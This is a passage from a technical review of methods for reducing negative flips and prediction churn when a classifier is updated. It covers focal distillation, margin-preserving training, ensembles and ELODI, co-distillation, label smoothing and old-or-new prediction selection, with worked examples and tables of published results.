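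Srivastava and colleagues applied the penalty to a warm-started network on CIFAR-10, after swapping some car and truck labels in the enlarged training set. Accuracy and compatibility both improved, but accuracy on cars and trucks often stayed below overall accuracy and didn't reach the level the network achieved without the wrong labels. The penalty probably filtered out part of the label noise, since the old model had learned from clean labels and the labels it agreed with were more likely to be correct.

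Yan and colleagues tested the rule with λ = 1 on larger networks. The table gives the negative flip rate (NFR) and the new model's error rate, first for an untreated update and then for one with the extra weight.

| Update | NFR | New model's error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 retrained on the same data | 6.44% → 5.72% | 30.29% → 29.34% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 4.89% → 3.78% | 25.85% → 24.41% |
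| ImageNet, ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 4.03% → 3.28% | 22.86% → 21.60% |
| ImageNet, half the images to all | 3.98% → 3.27% | 23.65% → 24.46% |
| ImageNet, half the classes to all | 8.05% → 7.70% | 23.65% → 23.74% |
| iNaturalist, same network and data | 7.77% → 11.07% | 41.06% → 45.47% |

They conclude that the method doesn't help, because a λ large enough to protect the old model's correct answers makes the network memorise those examples. That fits the iNaturalist result, where negative flips rose by more than 40%. But their conclusion is too harsh for ImageNet, where the method removed 4% to 23% of negative flips and lowered the error rate in three of the five updates.

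### The focal distillation loss

Yan and colleagues' own method, focal distillation, uses the old model's outputs as well as its record of right and wrong answers:

loss = L + (a + b × r) × D

D measures the distance between the two models' outputs. The weight a applies to every example, and b is added to it only where the old model was right. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives ordinary distillation. Setting a = 0 limits the copying to examples the old model classified correctly.

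Yan and colleagues tried two measures of the distance between the old and new models' outputs. Logit matching takes half the sum of the squared differences between their logits. Probability matching divides all logits by a number called the temperature, then uses the divergence between the resulting output probabilities. They found that probability matching reduced negative flips effectively only at a high temperature, around 100.

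At a temperature of 1, logits of 5, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%. The first class takes so much of the probability that the other two differ little. At a temperature of 100, the probabilities are 34.1%, 33.1% and 32.8%. The gaps between them are nearly proportional to the gaps between the logits, so matching these probabilities is much like matching logits. The choice between the two distances therefore made little difference. Logit matching had the lower NFR when the same network was retrained on ImageNet, 2.35% against 2.50%, but probability matching was slightly better in both updates to a larger network.

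Logit matching can hold on to old mistakes more firmly than the mixed labels of ordinary distillation. Suppose the network could fit each training example separately, and let w be the weight on D for that example. Setting the gradient of the published loss to zero gives:

new logits = old logits + (label − new probabilities) ÷ w

The label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so when the new model gives the correct class and a wrong class the same probability, the correct class's logit has gained exactly 1/w relative to the wrong one's. The correct class can end up with the higher logit only if its old logit was less than 1/w below the wrong class's. On the old model's errors w equals a, so with a = 1 the new model corrects a mistake only if the wrong class led by less than one logit. For example, if the correct answer is "wolf" and the old model gave it a logit of 2.5, training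 can correct the mistake if "dog" had a logit of 3, but not if it had 4.

Matching probabilities at a temperature of 1 interferes less with corrections. A weight of 1 on the divergence corresponds to α = 0.5, so the correct class always has the highest target for a single example. The one-logit limit is only a guide, because a real network can't fit every example separately, but it suggests why a method designed to allow corrections may still prevent many of them.

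### How much to copy the old model's mistakes

Yan and colleagues varied a and b for a ResNet-18 retrained with logit matching on the same ImageNet data. The positive flips in the last column are calculated from the error rates and the NFR.

| a (all examples) | b (extra where the old model was right) | New model's error | NFR | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
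| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% | 3.97% |
| 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.59% | 2.75% | 2.40% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.79% | 2.73% | 2.18% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| 1 | 10 | 30.44% | 2.39% | 2.19% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% | 3.63% |

Copying only the correct answers removed less than a fifth of the negative flips, while ordinary distillation removed about two fifths and had a slightly lower error rate. Yan and colleagues say the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all examples. For example, the old model might narrowly mistake a photograph of a wolf for a dog because the image lies close to the boundary between the two classes. If the new model trains only on the label for that image, it may move the boundary to classify this wolf correctly and start misclassifying similar dogs. Copying the old outputs on the wolf helps hold the boundary in place, at the risk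 of keeping the mistake.

In *Heirloom*'s tests, copying all of the old model's class probabilities gave 1.8 to 3.3 points higher accuracy and fewer negative flips than copying only its top class.

The ImageNet results agree with the experiment in which Jiang and colleagues gradually replaced the old model's outputs with true labels on the examples it got wrong. The ImageNet results also suggest that negative flips rise with churn.

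The best setting, a = 1 and b = 5, removed 64% of the negative flips. It is unclear how much of this came from favouring examples the old model got right. This setting also copies the old model six times as strongly as ordinary distillation does on those examples, which are probably most of the training set. A run with a uniform weight of, say, 5 on all examples would separate the effect of selecting examples from that of copying harder, but the study doesn't include one.

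Some indirect evidence favours copying the old model selectively. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared methods for replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50. Ordinary distillation had an error rate of 28.38% and a negative flip rate (NFR) of 3.20%, against 26.53% and 2.92% for focal distillation. These figures imply that focal distillation also corrected more of the old model's mistakes, with a positive flip rate of 6.6% against 5.1%. However, the focal distillation figures are identical to those Yan and colleagues had already published, while the untreated baseline is different, so the comparison may mix two training set-ups.

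In the ResNet-18 study, focal distillation also reduced the number of old errors that the new model corrected. These corrections, called positive flips, fell from 6.39% to 2.12%, a slightly larger drop than for negative flips. This loss matters little when a team retrains the same network on the same data, but more when the new model can improve on the old one.

The failure at b = 20 probably happened because the very large distillation term made training unstable, leaving the network both a poor copy of the old model and a poor classifier. Too much similarity to the old model is an unlikely cause, since a perfect copy would have no negative flips. The results for b = 5 and b = 10 are too close to tell apart, so the exact value seems unimportant within that range.

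Yan and colleagues found that focal distillation prevented negative flips at almost the same rate on images classified with high or low certainty, so its benefit isn't limited to borderline cases. They also found a higher negative flip rate on the training images than on the test images. Unfamiliar inputs therefore can't explain all the remaining flips, because many occur on training images, where the loss directly penalised differences from the old model.

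### The cost of copying a weaker model

Focal distillation reduces accuracy more when the old model is further behind the new one. All the updates below use ImageNet and logit matching, except that Zhao and colleagues don't specify the distance they use. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the drop in positive flips divided by the drop in negative flips.

| Update | Old model's error | New model's error, untreated → focal | NFR, untreated → focal | Corrections lost per new mistake avoided |
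|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 retrained on the same data | 30.24% | 30.29% → 30.47% | 6.44% → 2.35% | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% → 26.53% | 4.89% → 2.92% | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 30.24% | 22.86% → 23.83% | 4.03% → 2.56% | 1.7 |
| Same network, half the images to all | 28.45% | 23.65% → 24.77% | 3.98% → 2.85% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-18 on half the images to ResNet-50 on all | 35.69% | 23.81% → 27.90% | 3.56% → 2.44% | 4.3 |
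| The same update, run by Zhao and colleagues | 34.26% | 24.66% → 33.06% | 3.52% → 2.65% | 10.7 |

Compared with an ordinary update, focal distillation lowered accuracy by 0.2 points when the same network was retrained and by 0.7 when the new model was a ResNet-50. When the old model had also been trained on only half the images, the loss rose to 4.1 points in Yan and colleagues' test and 8.4 in Zhao and colleagues'. In Zhao and colleagues' version, an ordinary update would have gained 9.6 points, and focal distillation kept only an eighth of that. It avoided new mistakes on 0.9% of images but gave up corrections on 9.3%.

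The two experiments were similar, but Yan and colleagues trained with 2,048 images per step and Zhao and colleagues with 256, at the same starting learning rate. The untreated networks also differed slightly in accuracy. Neither difference clearly explains why the loss in accuracy doubled, and the weights a and b may have differed too. Yan and colleagues' paper says in one place that the old model was trained on half the classes and in another that it was trained on half the samples. The second description must be correct, because a model that had never seen half the classes would get more than 35% of the full test set wrong.

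Zhao and colleagues attribute the large increase in error to the old model's poor performance, and their iNaturalist results support this. An old model trained on half the images of each species had an error rate of 78.88%. Focal distillation raised the new model's error rate from 35.95% to 66.91%, while the negative flip rate fell only from 3.82% to 2.00%.

A weak old model is a poor target even when most of the weight is on its correct answers. With a = 1 and b = 5, each correct answer counts six times as much as an error. If the old model is right on 70% of training examples, its errors receive about 7% of the total copying weight. If it is right on only 21%, they receive 39%. Logit matching also makes the new model copy the old one's low confidence on examples it got right, which limits how much more confident the new model can become as it learns.

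Extra weight on the labels avoids both problems. When Yan and colleagues updated from a ResNet-18 trained on half the images to a ResNet-50 trained on all of them, it lowered the NFR slightly, from 3.56% to 3.12%, and reduced the error rate from 23.81% to 23.30%. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that the simple penalty worked better than imitation when the old model was weak. A team replacing a poor model should probably try the simple penalty first.

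### Updates that add classes

Focal distillation helps less when an update adds classes. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of ImageNet classes from 500 to 1,000, the method lowered the NFR on the original classes only from 8.05% to 7.37%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, from November 2025, attributes the difficulty to shrinking margins. An image's margin is the logit of its correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. Adding classes adds competing logits, so margins tend to shrink and a smaller change can flip a prediction. In a demonstration on CIFAR-10, adding the class "dog" interfered with the old class "cat".

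The method, margin-preserving training, adds a constant k to the logit of every new class during training:

loss = −log [exp(z_y + Δ_y) ÷ Σᵢ exp(zᵢ + Δᵢ)]

Here z is a logit, y is the correct class, and Δ is k for new classes and 0 for old ones. During training, the constant k raises the logits of the new classes, so the correct logit for an image of an old class must exceed them by more to reach the same loss. The finished model runs without the constant, which leaves the old classes with wider margins.

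The table shows the effect with one old class and one new class, assuming training brings the adjusted probability of the correct class to 90%. The last two columns give the correct class's probability after the constant is removed.

| k | Image of the old class | Image of the new class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 67% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 14% |

With k = 4, training treats the new class as learned even though the finished model would assign its images to the old class. This is the underfitting that the method has to avoid. It therefore trains a separate network on all the classes with the ordinary loss, and adds two focal distillation terms:

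total loss = loss above + λ × (focal distillation from the old model) + λ × (focal distillation from the separate network)

The separate network learned the new classes without a handicap, so copying it should restore the new classes' logits. The researchers set λ to 1.0 for probability matching and 0.4 for logit matching.

They tested the method on updates that doubled the number of classes. For ViT, a pretrained image network, they trained only the final layer. The results below use probability matching. The error on new classes is calculated from the published rates for old classes and for all classes.

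| Update | NFR: untreated / focal distillation / margin-preserving | Error on old classes, untreated → margin-preserving | Error on new classes, untreated → margin-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 9.15% / 8.09% / 6.09% | 28.4% → 24.7% | 37.4% → 40.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 6.14% / 5.21% / 3.79% | 22.3% → 19.2% | 30.4% → 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 14.04% / 11.94% / 9.26% | 40.4% → 34.3% | 37.8% → 42.8% |
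| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 12.20% / 10.22% / 8.62% | 37.3% → 33.0% | 35.4% → 39.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 7.08% / 6.88% / 3.26% | 19.4% → 15.2% | 19.8% → 23.9% |

Margin-preserving training removed 29% to 54% of the negative flips, and in every test it removed more than focal distillation did. It also beat Zhao and colleagues' method, which distils an ensemble of new models. The error rate over all classes fell slightly each time, but in four of the five tests, 3 to 5 points of error shifted from the old classes to the new ones. Only the ImageNet update to a larger network protected the old classes with almost no harm to the new ones.

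The second distillation source therefore seems to correct only part of the underfitting. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, adding the constant without any distillation raised the error on new classes from 37.4% to 42.0%. With the full method, the error was 40.8% using probability matching and 42.8% using logit matching. The published comparison also can't isolate the effect of the second source, because the run without the constant apparently left out the separate network as well. Its results are identical to those for focal distillation from the old model.

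Simply weighting the old model's correct answers also did better here than Yan and colleagues' conclusion suggests. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, it lowered the NFR to 7.24%, below both forms of focal distillation.

Margin-preserving training requires one extra network for each update and a suitable value of k. On CIFAR-100, the researchers tried several values and chose 4. They used 1.5 on ImageNet, where a similar search would have taken too much computation. A larger k generally reduced negative flips, so a team can raise it if users depend heavily on the old classes. If the update is meant to recognise the new classes, the team should check accuracy on those classes separately before choosing k.

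## Averaging several models

Distillation reduces negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, which also limits how much the new model can improve. An ensemble reduces negative flips without this imitation. Part of every network's output depends on chance, and averaging several networks cancels much of it, so two ensembles tend to disagree less than two single networks.

### How averaging shrinks the difference

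Zhao and colleagues derive the size of this effect for one input at a time. Suppose a team trains the old design many times from different random initial weights. The input's logits then vary around an average μ₁ with covariance Σ₁, a matrix that records how much each logit varies and how the logits vary together. For the new design, the average is μ₂ and the covariance is Σ₂. Each deployed version averages the logits of m independently trained networks.

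1. The covariances of independent quantities add, so the sum of m old networks' logits has covariance mΣ₁.
2. Dividing the sum by m divides its covariance by m², which leaves Σ₁/m. The new ensemble's covariance is Σ₂/m for the same reason.
3. Subtracting one independent ensemble from the other again adds their covariances.

average difference = μ₁ − μ₂

covariance of the difference = (Σ₁ + Σ₂) ÷ m

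If both versions have the same design and training data, μ₁ equals μ₂ and the difference shrinks toward zero as m grows. Its typical size is proportional to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many networks. If the designs differ, the random part shrinks in the same way but μ₁ − μ₂ remains. Where μ₁ and μ₂ favour different classes, the prediction will almost certainly change however many networks the team adds.

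Zhao and colleagues checked this by training 256 ResNet-18s on ImageNet, splitting them in half and drawing random ensembles from each half. For individual images, the distance between the two ensembles' logits followed the predicted distribution. When they compared ResNet-18 ensembles with ResNet-50 ensembles, the distance shrank more slowly and settled around a value above zero.

In another experiment, researchers trained networks to tell Labradors from French bulldogs and plotted their logits. When one network replaced another, the predicted breed changed for some images that the old network had classified by a wide margin, because the new network's logits for those images were far from the old one's. Fewer of these predictions changed when the old and new models were each an average of three networks.

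### Stability without higher accuracy

Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, and this alone reduces the number of errors that could be negative flips. A two-class example separates the two effects. A prediction is right when the input's margin (the correct class's logit minus the other class's) is positive. Suppose that half the inputs have an average margin of +1 and half have −1, and that each input's margin varies between training runs, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A negative flip occurs when the old version is right and the new one is wrong, so its probability is the product of the two middle columns below.

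| Networks averaged on each side | Standard deviation of margin | Right, if average margin is +1 | Right, if average margin is −1 | Accuracy | Negative flip rate (NFR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 50% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 50% | 13.3% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50% | 2.2% |

Averaging several models of the same design moves the prediction for each input toward the answer that the design gives on average, right or wrong. Accuracy rises on half of the inputs and falls equally on the other half, so it stays at 50% overall, while almost all the flips disappear.

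If the design changed, averaging would not remove all flips. Suppose the new design's average margin is −1 instead of +1 on 5% of all inputs, and +1 instead of −1 on another 5%. Accuracy is still 50%, but the NFR approaches 5% rather than zero as the ensembles grow.

### Ensembles of image networks

When Yan and colleagues replaced one ensemble of 16 ResNet-18s with another trained on the same ImageNet images, the NFR was 1.70%, compared with 6.44% for single networks. The ensembles also had a lower error rate, about 26% compared with 30%, but this explains little of the drop in NFR. If the relative NFR had stayed at its single-network level of 30.5%, the ensembles' higher accuracy would have lowered the NFR only to about 5.9%.

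The covariance formula gives a rough forecast of the NFR. A change in an input's margin can flip the prediction only if the margin was smaller than the change. If average margins are spread evenly around zero, the NFR is therefore proportional to the typical change, and averaging m networks should multiply the NFR by 1/√m. The table compares this forecast with the published results, using ensemble sizes worked out from parameter counts where necessary.

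| Update | Networks per side | New version's error, single → ensemble | NFR, single → ensemble | NFR remaining | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 retrained | 16 | 30.29% → 25.98% | 6.44% → 1.70% | 26% | 25% |
| iNaturalist, same network retrained | 16 | 41.06% → 35.42% | 7.77% → 2.01% | 26% | 25% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 16 | 25.85% → 22.20% | 4.89% → 1.64% | 34% | 25% |
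| ImageNet, half the images to all | 4 | 23.65% → 22.09% | 3.98% → 2.75% | 69% | 50% |
| ImageNet, half the classes to all | 4 | 23.65% → 21.98% | 8.05% → 6.72% | 83% | 50% |

The forecast is close when the versions differ only by chance. It is too optimistic when the design changes, and more so when the data changes, because both shift the averages. Some of these shifts are the improvement the team wants. Others come from accidents of the training sample, and averaging networks trained on the same sample cannot cancel these because the networks share them. This is why bagging worked in the earlier experiments on molecules and materials where averaging over initial weights did not.

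The gap also grows with the difference between designs. Zhao and colleagues replaced eight ResNet-18s with eight networks of a newer design. The ensembles had 55% fewer negative flips than single networks when the new design was ResNet-50, 53% fewer for the deeper ResNet-101, 45% fewer for DenseNet-161 and 31% fewer for Swin-Tiny, which belongs to a different family of networks, transformers.

As Yan and colleagues added networks, the error rate soon levelled off but the NFR kept falling, as in the two-class example. They suggest that the NFR might reach zero even when the design changes. Based on the derivation, it would probably level off above zero in that case, and Zhao and colleagues report that it does level off.

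An ensemble of 16 models takes 16 times as much computation as a single model to train and to run on every input, and the ResNet-50 ensemble has 409 million parameters to store instead of 25 million. The old version must be an ensemble too, so a team has to take on the extra computation and storage before the update that benefits. Yan and colleagues consider this impractical for large services and present the ensemble as a target for methods that need fewer resources.

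### Distilling an ensemble into one network

ELODI, short for ensemble logit difference inhibition, is Zhao and colleagues' attempt to get this stability from a single network. For each version, the team follows the same steps:

1. Train eight networks of the version's own design on its data, from different random initial weights.
2. Train a ninth network of the same design on the true labels and on the average logits of the other eight.
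3. Deploy the ninth network and discard the rest.

The eight networks' average lies close to the design's overall average, μ. Two networks trained toward separate ensembles of the same design therefore have nearly the same target, although neither copies the other. The loss for the ninth network is:

loss = 0.2 × L + 0.8 × Σₖ (zₖ − z̄ₖ)²

L is the ordinary loss, z is the network's logit and z̄ is the ensemble's average logit. The sum covers only the ten classes with the highest logits. Zhao and colleagues chose these because the wrong class predicted in a negative flip usually already ranked high in the old model's logits. Matching all 1,000 ImageNet classes gave a slightly higher NFR, 2.18% compared with 2.11% for the top ten.

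The table shows an update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50. The positive flips are calculated from the other figures.

| | Old version's error | New version's error | NFR | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 30.24% | 24.66% | 4.30% | 9.88% |
| Focal distillation | 30.24% | 26.53% | 2.92% | 6.63% |
| Ensembles of eight | 26.34% | 22.44% | 1.95% | 5.85% |
| ELODI | 30.95% | 23.10% | 2.11% | 9.96% |

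ELODI removed about half the negative flips and kept all the corrections, which focal distillation did not. The ensembles had fewer positive flips because the old ensemble was already more accurate. A small drawback is that the ResNet-18 trained with ELODI was 0.7 points less accurate than one trained without it.

ELODI's training does not involve the old model, so it also avoids the main weakness of focal distillation, which is that copying a poor old model increases the new model's error. In the earlier update from a ResNet-18 trained on half the images, the new model's error was 23.10% with ELODI and 33.06% with focal distillation. The NFR was also lower with ELODI, at 2.21% compared with 2.65%.

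Zhao and colleagues found that mixing designs in an ensemble did not lower the NFR, although it often improves accuracy. Guiding the ResNet-50 with eight different designs of similar accuracy gave an NFR of 2.25%, compared with 2.18% for eight ResNet-50s. Guiding it with eight ResNet-18s lowered the NFR to 2.06% but raised the error rate to 26.82%, so the ensemble should use the same design as the new model.

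On text, ELODI reduced negative flips almost as much as a full ensemble did. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT twice on AG News, with an error rate of about 5.9% each time. The NFR was 0.934% with neither method, 0.289% with ELODI and 0.263% with ensembles of eight models. On a test set of 7,600 articles, these rates correspond to 71, 22 and 20 negative flips.

No version imitates a particular predecessor, so a team that updates repeatedly doesn't have to choose which earlier model to copy. In a chain from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, ELODI kept the NFR between 2.04% and 2.25% for every pair of versions, including the first and last, compared with 3.92% to 4.41% for untreated models. ELODI also did better than three ways of applying focal distillation along the chain. The paper gives both 3.92% and 4.30% for the untreated first step, so the exact reduction is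 uncertain.

Serving takes no more compute than before, but training takes more because the team trains nine networks instead of one and runs the other eight while training the ninth. Computing the ensemble's logits once in advance reduces this work, but in one comparison it raised the NFR from 2.15% to 2.38% and the error rate from 23.81% to 24.26%.

### Training two networks together

*Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018) describes co-distillation, which needs only two networks and no separate distillation stage. Two copies of a network start from different random weights and train normally at first. Each copy's loss then gains a term that penalizes differences between its predictions and the other copy's. Adding this term later keeps the copies from becoming alike too early. After training, a team can deploy either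 copy.

They tested it on about 43 million online advertising records, using the network to predict the probability of a click. They trained each type of model repeatedly and measured how much the predicted probability changed from one run to the next, not how often predictions flipped. The average change was 0.029 for a single network, 0.022 for an ensemble of two and 0.019 for a co-distilled network, which is about 35% less than for the single network. The ranges for the ensemble and the co-distilled network overlap, so the co-distilled network is not clearly more stable, but it needs half the computation to serve.

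To find further improvements, Bhojanapalli and colleagues studied when two models can predict different classes. A model's lead is the gap between its highest and second-highest probabilities. They proved that two models' predictions can differ only if the absolute differences between their probabilities add up to more than the smaller lead. For example, if both models have a lead of 0.30, the differences must total more than 0.30.

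This suggests either bringing the probabilities closer together or increasing the lead. For the first, they use co-distillation with a symmetric measure of divergence. For the second, they add an entropy regulariser, which rewards a network for concentrating its probability on few classes:

loss = (1 − w) × L + w × H, where H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here p is the network's probability for each class and w sets the strength. The table gives churn between independent training runs, and negative flips calculated from the published figures. In ensemble distillation, one network learns from two others.

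| | Training cost | CIFAR-100: churn / negative flips | ImageNet: churn / negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1× | 26.8% / 8.4% | 15.2% / 4.5% |
| Entropy regulariser | 1× | 26.6% / 8.3% | 14.9% / 4.4% |
| Ensemble distillation | 3× | 18.9% / 5.9% | 12.9% / 3.7% |
| Symmetric co-distillation | 2× | 17.7% / 7.0% | 11.5% / 3.9% |
| Both of their methods | 2× | 17.1% / 5.5% | 11.1% / 3.3% |

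By itself, the entropy regulariser removed only 1% to 4% of the churn on five datasets. A larger lead doesn't make a prediction more stable if the differences between models grow with it. Doubling every logit, for instance, makes a network more confident without changing any prediction. Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently beat ensemble distillation. That holds for churn when they use co-distillation. But on these two datasets, co-distillation without the regulariser left slightly more negative flips than ensemble distillation, because more of the churn it removed was among wrong answers.

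The regulariser also harms calibration. On ImageNet, it raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.7 to 6.2 percentage points. Symmetric co-distillation reduced the gap to 2.4 points, and combining the two methods gave 3.9. A team that uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which cases a person should review, may prefer co-distillation alone.

### Softer labels

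Label smoothing steadies training by changing only the labels. It takes a share s of the probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

target = (1 − s) × true label + s ÷ K

Bahri and Jiang (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, point out that standard label smoothing treats a mislabelled example like any other. They first train an ordinary network and find, for each training example, the 5 to 500 examples with the most similar logits. They then replace part of the even spread across classes with the average label of those neighbours. If a photograph labelled "dog" sits among photographs labelled "wolf", its target moves toward "wolf". Finally, they train a second network on the new targets.

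They trained each method five times on the same data and measured churn between the runs. Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples.

| | Untreated | Label smoothing | With neighbours | Mixup | Co-distillation | Five networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 9.6% | 12.5% | 6.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.1% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 7.5% | 4.1% |
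| CelebA (smiling or not) | 7.3% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| Phishing websites | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The neighbour method improved on plain smoothing in all six of Bahri and Jiang's tests, usually with slightly higher accuracy. Part of its lead may come from the search for good settings, because they tried 180 combinations of settings for their own method and only nine strengths for plain smoothing, and chose among them by test accuracy.

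Averaging five networks did best on all six datasets. On five of them, it cut churn to between 41% and 49% of the untreated level, close to the predicted 1/√5 (about 45%). Bahri and Jiang discourage comparing the ensemble directly with the other methods because it takes five times as much compute to serve.

### Why a fixed old model limits the benefit

In these tests, both the old and new models used averaging. In a first update, however, the old model is usually a single network already in service, and averaging the new model does not reduce the randomness in the old one's predictions.

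In the two-class example, suppose the old model is a single network and the new one is an ensemble of 16. On inputs with an average margin of −1, the old network is right 31% of the time by chance. The ensemble gets almost all of these inputs wrong, because averaging removes most of the random variation that lets a single network get some of them right. The NFR is 15.9%, compared with 21.3% for two single networks and 2.2% for two ensembles.

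The covariance of the difference is now Σ₁ + Σ₂/m, so the old model's contribution, Σ₁, remains however large m becomes. If the two designs vary equally, averaging can reduce the typical difference by at most 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. If margins are also spread evenly around zero, steadier training could remove at most the same share of negative flips.

Jiang and colleagues tested several of these methods against a fixed old model and judged them ineffective. That judgment is a little harsh, but the methods reduced churn at cold accuracy only modestly.

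| | Cold start | Co-distillation | Distillation toward the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.0% | 44.6% | 29.1% |
| Electricity | 18.2% | 14.9% | 9.0% |
| Bank | 10.0% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Co-distillation removed 14% to 25% of the churn, though some of that reduction may be due to a warm start, since both networks began from the old model's weights. Distillation toward the old model removed 44% to 50%. It can exceed the limit because it copies the old model's particular outputs, including those that were right or wrong by chance.

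ELODI faces the same problem when the old model is an ordinary network. Zhao and colleagues deal with it by adding a second target:

distillation loss = α × (distance from the old model) + (1 − α) × (distance from the new ensemble)

In a chain of versions that began with an ordinary ResNet-18, this lowered the NFR for every pair. The NFR relative to the ResNet-18 was still about 2.5% or more, higher than the 2.1% achieved when both models were trained with ELODI.

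*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* retested ELODI in five updates that doubled the number of classes, each with an ordinary old model. ELODI removed 17% to 30% of the negative flips. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, it lowered the NFR from 9.15% to 7.61%, but matching only the ten highest logits lowered it only to 9.07%. Margin-preserving training, which needs one extra network instead of eight, lowered it to 6.09%.

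Zhao and colleagues had reported a much larger effect when a ResNet-50 trained on all the classes replaced a ResNet-18 trained on half of them, with ELODI reducing the NFR from 14.07% to 4.10%. The retest of that kind of update found a similar NFR with ELODI, 4.27%, but an NFR of only 6.14% without it. Much of the original 71% reduction is therefore probably due to an unusually high NFR before ELODI was applied.

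A team that adopts one of these methods should expect most of the benefit from its second update onward, when both the old and the new model use it.

### Cheaper ensembles

The simplest imitation of an ensemble is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that one network behaves somewhat like an average of many. In Zhao and colleagues' update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, it lowered the NFR only from 4.30% to 4.08%. The imagined members share most of their weights, so their errors are correlated and don't cancel well. For m members with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of the average is:

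σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ m)

With ρ = 0.5, even a thousand members cannot reduce the variance by more than half.

Duplication is a similar problem for ensembles of decision trees. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (November 2026) averaged thousands of trees that fit the data almost equally well.

Averaging near-equivalent trees made predictions more stable. It sometimes matched subbagging, which averages models trained on random subsets of the data, but it was not better overall in any of the tests. In one test, 5,497 trees produced only 347 distinct sets of predictions, so the ensemble was much less varied than its size suggests.

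Small ensembles can also give unstable predictions on some inputs. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that two ensembles of the same size and training procedure can still disagree near a decision boundary, and recommends identifying those inputs individually. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) has ensembles of two, five or ten models predict only when every member agrees. Larger ensembles agreed with one another more often on the inputs they answered. But each added member may disagree with the others, so larger ensembles answer fewer inputs, and someone has to handle the rest.

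These three studies concern agreement between similar models, which is only indirect evidence about negative flips after an update with new data. For such updates, Adam and colleagues report that combining only the old and new models reduces churn more efficiently than an ensemble.

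## Keeping the old model and choosing between predictions

A team can also leave the new model's training unchanged and deal with negative flips afterwards. It keeps the old model in service, runs both models on every input, and chooses which prediction to use. Adam and colleagues call this Accumulated Model Combination. They turned to it after concluding from their gradient experiment that no single model can be trained without negative flips. They train the new model on all the data from a cold start.

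The simplest rule compares the two models' confidence, which is the probability each model gives to its predicted class. It uses the new prediction if the new model is more confident and the old prediction otherwise. A stricter rule also compares each model's average confidence in its final answer over all its training epochs. This average is higher for a model that settled on its answer early than for one whose predictions fluctuated. The stricter rule uses the new prediction only if the new model scores higher on both measures.

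Computing the second score exactly requires running a saved copy of the model from every epoch. Adam and colleagues instead average the scores they recorded during training for the ten most similar validation examples. This approximation makes the combined rule less effective on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the negative flip rate (NFR) rose from 2.18% with exact scores to 2.80%, and accuracy fell from 52.4% to 50.4%.

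### What choosing can and cannot do

With two predictions to choose from, there are four cases:

| Old model | New model | If the rule picks the old model | If the rule picks the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Right | Wrong | Negative flip prevented | Negative flip remains |
| Wrong | Right | Positive flip lost | Positive flip kept |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

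A negative flip requires a right answer from the old model and a wrong answer in service. Only the second row allows this, and every input in that row is already a negative flip of the new model. No rule for choosing can therefore add one, however badly it chooses. For the same reason, no rule can add a positive flip, and it loses one each time it picks the old model in the third row. Hence:

accuracy of the combination − accuracy of the new model = negative flips prevented − positive flips lost

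The guarantee is weak, because even tossing a coin to choose a model for each input satisfies it. This would prevent half the negative flips on average, but it would also lose half the positive flips and put accuracy midway between those of the two models. A useful rule has to pick the old model more often on negative flips than on positive flips, without knowing which model is right.

### The accuracy guarantee

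Adam and colleagues prove that the confidence rule is at least as accurate as the new model if the models are perfectly calibrated, so that confidence matches accuracy at every level. The argument has three steps:

1. A perfectly calibrated model's accuracy equals its average confidence.
2. The rule always serves the more confident prediction, so its average confidence is at least the new model's.
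3. If the combination is calibrated too, its accuracy is also at least the new model's.

The third step needs an assumption of its own, because two calibrated models don't always make a calibrated combination. Suppose that half the inputs are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy half | Hard half | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% confident, 90% right | 60% confident, 60% right | 75% |
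| New model | 80% confident, 100% right | 80% confident, 60% right | 80% |
| Confidence rule | Old model, 90% right | New model, 60% right | 75% |

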